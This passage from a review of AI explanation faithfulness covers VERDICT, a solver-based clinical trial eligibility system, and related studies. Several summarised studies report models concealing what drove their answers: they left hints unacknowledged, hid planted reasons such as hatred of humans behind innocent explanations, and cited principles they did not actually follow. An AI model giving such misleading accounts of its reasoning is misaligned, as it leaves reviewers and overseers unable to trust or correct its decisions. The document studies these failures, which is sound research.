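4. A language model puts the result into words, for example: "Ineligible because the patient takes insulin. Without insulin she would qualify, provided her eGFR is at least 45."

If the woman did not take insulin, VERDICT would assume that her eGFR is high enough and find her eligible. The solver fills unresolved gaps in the patient's favour whenever the rule allows it. The assumption is then the most useful part of the rationale, because a reviewer can see from it which test to order.

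The pivotal condition might be less useful in that case, because changing any one of the five values could make her ineligible and the solver counts all changes equally. The solver could report that she would be ineligible if she were under 18, which is true but doesn't help a reviewer.

Patients could also mistake a pivotal condition for advice. This woman might conclude that she should stop taking insulin, which could be dangerous. The researchers warn against presenting pivotal conditions to patients as clinical guidance.

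### Why a reviewer can't see what drove the decision

A language model could write the same sentence about insulin without using a solver. Suppose another system rejects the woman because her kidney test is missing, but writes that she is ineligible because she takes insulin. A reviewer who checks the record will find the insulin and confirm that the trial forbids it. The faithful and unfaithful rationales are identical, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by reading carefully.

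Changing the patient's record can show whether a system's decision depends on the reasons it gives. If someone removes the insulin from it and runs both systems again, VERDICT's decision changes and the other system's doesn't. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise concludes that reviewers can use checklists to check what a model stated but not why it stated it, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

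Researchers often intervene by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In an earlier experiment, Chen's team at Anthropic (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

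Reviewers often see only the final answer and a short explanation, which reveal less than the full reasoning. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a model was given a hint suggesting a wrong answer and gave that answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. The visible answer left out the hint in about two-thirds of cases. These figures are approximate because Young used a keyword search to find mentions of the hint, and because a model might sometimes have chosen the same wrong answer without it.

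Asking a model for its reason doesn't reliably reveal it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted reasons in three models' reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models usually left him out. When asked why, they disclosed plausible planted reasons like this one 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of the time. The rates fell to 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% when the planted reason was hatred of humans. When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they gave innocent explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

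These experiments planted reasons that a model might have learned to leave out, so the rates may not apply to ordinary decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models mostly on more routine judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also made people's predictions more accurate.

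But between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study led every predictor to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first case would have had no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 followed the principle.

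Showing reviewers the full reasoning may not solve the problem. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. They were right 29% of the time, when chance was 25%. Confirming that a decision is correct also doesn't show that its rationale is faithful. On clinical questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful reasons than incorrect ones.

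### Removing the stated reasons

VERDICT's developers tested faithfulness by editing the records of patients whom a system had rejected, so that the stated reasons no longer applied. One language model made the edits and another checked them. The system then judged the edited records. The table gives results for systems built on GPT-4.1, with accuracy measured on 552 patient-trial pairs.

| System | How it decides | Accuracy | Rejections reversed after the edit |
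|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | Translates into logic and uses a solver | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| LLMMatch | Gives one overall judgment | 87.9% | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | Judges each criterion, then the whole case | 82.8% | 26.6% |
| CoT LLM | Reasons through each criterion before deciding | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | Judges each criterion, with a fixed rule to combine them | 59.2% | 61.1% |

LLMMatch was almost as accurate as VERDICT, but it still rejected about half of the patients when its stated reasons no longer applied. Either those reasons had not caused the rejection, or LLMMatch had left out another sufficient reason. In both cases, a doctor who fixed the stated problem would wrongly expect the patient to qualify.

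Asking LLMMatch to list the changes needed for eligibility raised the rate only to 57.7%. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also concludes that models' accounts of what would change their answers are unreliable.

Once the rule and record are in logical form, changing VERDICT's pivotal conditions always reverses its decision, because of how the solver finds them. The 84.3% is below 100% because VERDICT had to translate each edited record again, and some edits were faulty.

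That figure is also uncertain, because a clinician who examined a sample of the edits accepted by the checking model found only 7 of 15 valid for VERDICT, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. Correcting for this gave rates of 80.9% for VERDICT (95% interval 56% to 95%) and 72.7% for CoT LLM (95% interval 65% to 82%). The test also covered only rejections, so it doesn't show how accurate VERDICT's stated conditions for losing eligibility are.

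### Accuracy and one clinician's preferences

The patients in these tests were invented, and the reference answers for the 552 pairs came from a majority vote of five GPT-5 judges. The researchers also tested VERDICT on 363 pairs with official human judgments, using GPT-5-mini. VERDICT scored 0.828 on F1, the measure also used for the content-moderation tags, and LLMMatch scored 0.776. DLSC, which also uses a solver, scored 0.700, so adding a solver does not by itself make decisions more accurate.

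VERDICT also handles missing information consistently because it applies the policy to each condition before the solver decides. LLMMatch and ZSPM reached the decision the policy required only 71% to 81% of the time, even though they were given the policy's result for every missing value.

The study measured properties of VERDICT's rationales and one clinician's opinion of them. No clinician used the rationales to make these decisions, so the study doesn't show that they improve decisions. The clinician, a co-author of the paper, recorded a verdict on each of 32 pairs and then compared VERDICT's rationale with one from ZSPM or LLMMatch, without knowing which was which. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 24 cases, preferred the other in three and called five a tie. VERDICT's rationales also received higher ratings for completeness, traceability to the record, coherence, actionability and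 support for the decision.

The clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 of the 16 cases where its decision disagreed with the reference answer, and in 11 of the 16 where it agreed. The 32 cases were split evenly by design. The sample is small and the reference answers are imperfect, but these results don't suggest that an expert would like a VERDICT rationale less when its decision is wrong.

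The clinician's verdict differed from the reference answer in 15 cases. For these, the researchers showed the clinician the five judges' reasoning and up to three rationales that supported the reference answer. The clinician then changed four verdicts to match the reference answer, called ten cases ambiguous and kept one verdict. These changes could reflect persuasion as easily as better judgment, because the added rationales all supported the same side.

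### Where errors can still enter

The solver guarantees only that the decision follows from the translated rule and record. If the language model misread "neither insulin nor steroids" as excluding only people who take both, VERDICT would find the woman eligible, because she takes only insulin. The derivation would be valid, and changing the pivotal conditions would still reverse the decision, so the rationale would faithfully explain a wrong decision. A reviewer could find the mistake only by comparing the rationale with the original rule. In the tests, VERDICT got one decision wrong because it read an "or" as an "and".

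The researchers had a separate language model check the translation of 348 criteria from 40 trials, and it judged 94.3% fully correct. The errors included mishandled negation and missing conditions. In at least four trials, VERDICT also translated only part of a numerical range, for example turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". The researchers counted these range errors separately, so the 94.3% does not account for them. Translation errors changed 10 of the 363 decisions. The researchers did not audit the translation of patient records in the same way.

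Missing information caused more disagreements with the reference answers, 31 of the 59 on those 363 pairs. How to handle it is partly a value judgment. A hospital that treats missing information as a reason to reject will turn away more patients with sparse records. Mistaken rejections are hard to notice because trial staff may never look at the patients the system rejects.

VERDICT's status labels could help select such cases for review. An operator could have people review every rejection whose pivotal condition is imputed, since the patient may have lost a place in the trial because of a value nobody recorded. The researchers did not test this use.

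The final wording can also be misleading. In one published example, VERDICT assessed the trial eligibility of a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea. Its rationale marked the requirement for a stable medical history with no relevant change in medication as "met", but later listed changes in medication among the things to confirm. Three other systems had found no information about this in the record. The example doesn't show whether the mistake came from the translation or the wording, but a reader who stopped at "met" would wrongly assume that the record contained this information.

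According to another rationale, a 65-year-old man's age was "decisive" for his eligibility. It also listed 12 items to confirm, including whether a scan had shown the blood clot in his lung that the trial required. The researchers did not separately check how accurately the wording conveyed the solver's results. They warn that a formal derivation may make reviewers less careful about the evidence it starts from, and recommend displaying that evidence at least as prominently as the derivation.

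### Drawing the reasons as a graph

A written derivation with many conditions can be hard to follow. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a diagram would help people judge a rationale. The system puts each claim in a box and draws lines to show which claims support or oppose others. The boxes contain short phrases, and readers can open them for the full text or hide whole branches.

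The 204 participants each did 15 puzzles. Some had verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, and others had to complete visual patterns. For each type, one group saw rationales as graphs and another saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. Everyone gave an answer, read the rationale and then gave a final answer. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer.

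| Effect of graphs compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that people replaced with the correct one | 12.7 points more | 23.3 points fewer |
| Wrong AI answers that people followed | 14.4 points fewer | No significant change |
| Right AI answers that people rejected | No significant change | 18.6 points more |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
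| Time per puzzle | No clear difference | 28.2 seconds, against 36.7 with text |

With both types of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions. Similarly, the people who judged the fat content of meals preferred the less useful explanations.

Graphs helped only with hard verbal puzzles, where people followed wrong answers 19.9 points less often than with text. The benefit seemed concentrated among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. A reader can find the faulty step in a verbal puzzle by following the lines from clue to conclusion, but a visual puzzle requires comparing each written claim with the picture. Participants asked for explanations drawn on the picture itself, which is how the highlighted routes through mazes worked.

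The researchers supplied the answers and GPT-5.4 wrote rationales to support them, so the rationales did not record how a system had reached its decision. The graphs still helped people find errors in verbal puzzles, which fits the earlier point that an unfaithful rationale can be useful for adjudication.

Trial eligibility rules resemble the verbal puzzles, so a graph might help a reviewer compare VERDICT's derivation with the original rule. Wang and colleagues did not test eligibility decisions. They found which format was better for each type of puzzle, but they had no group that worked without a rationale, so they could not tell whether either format was better than none.
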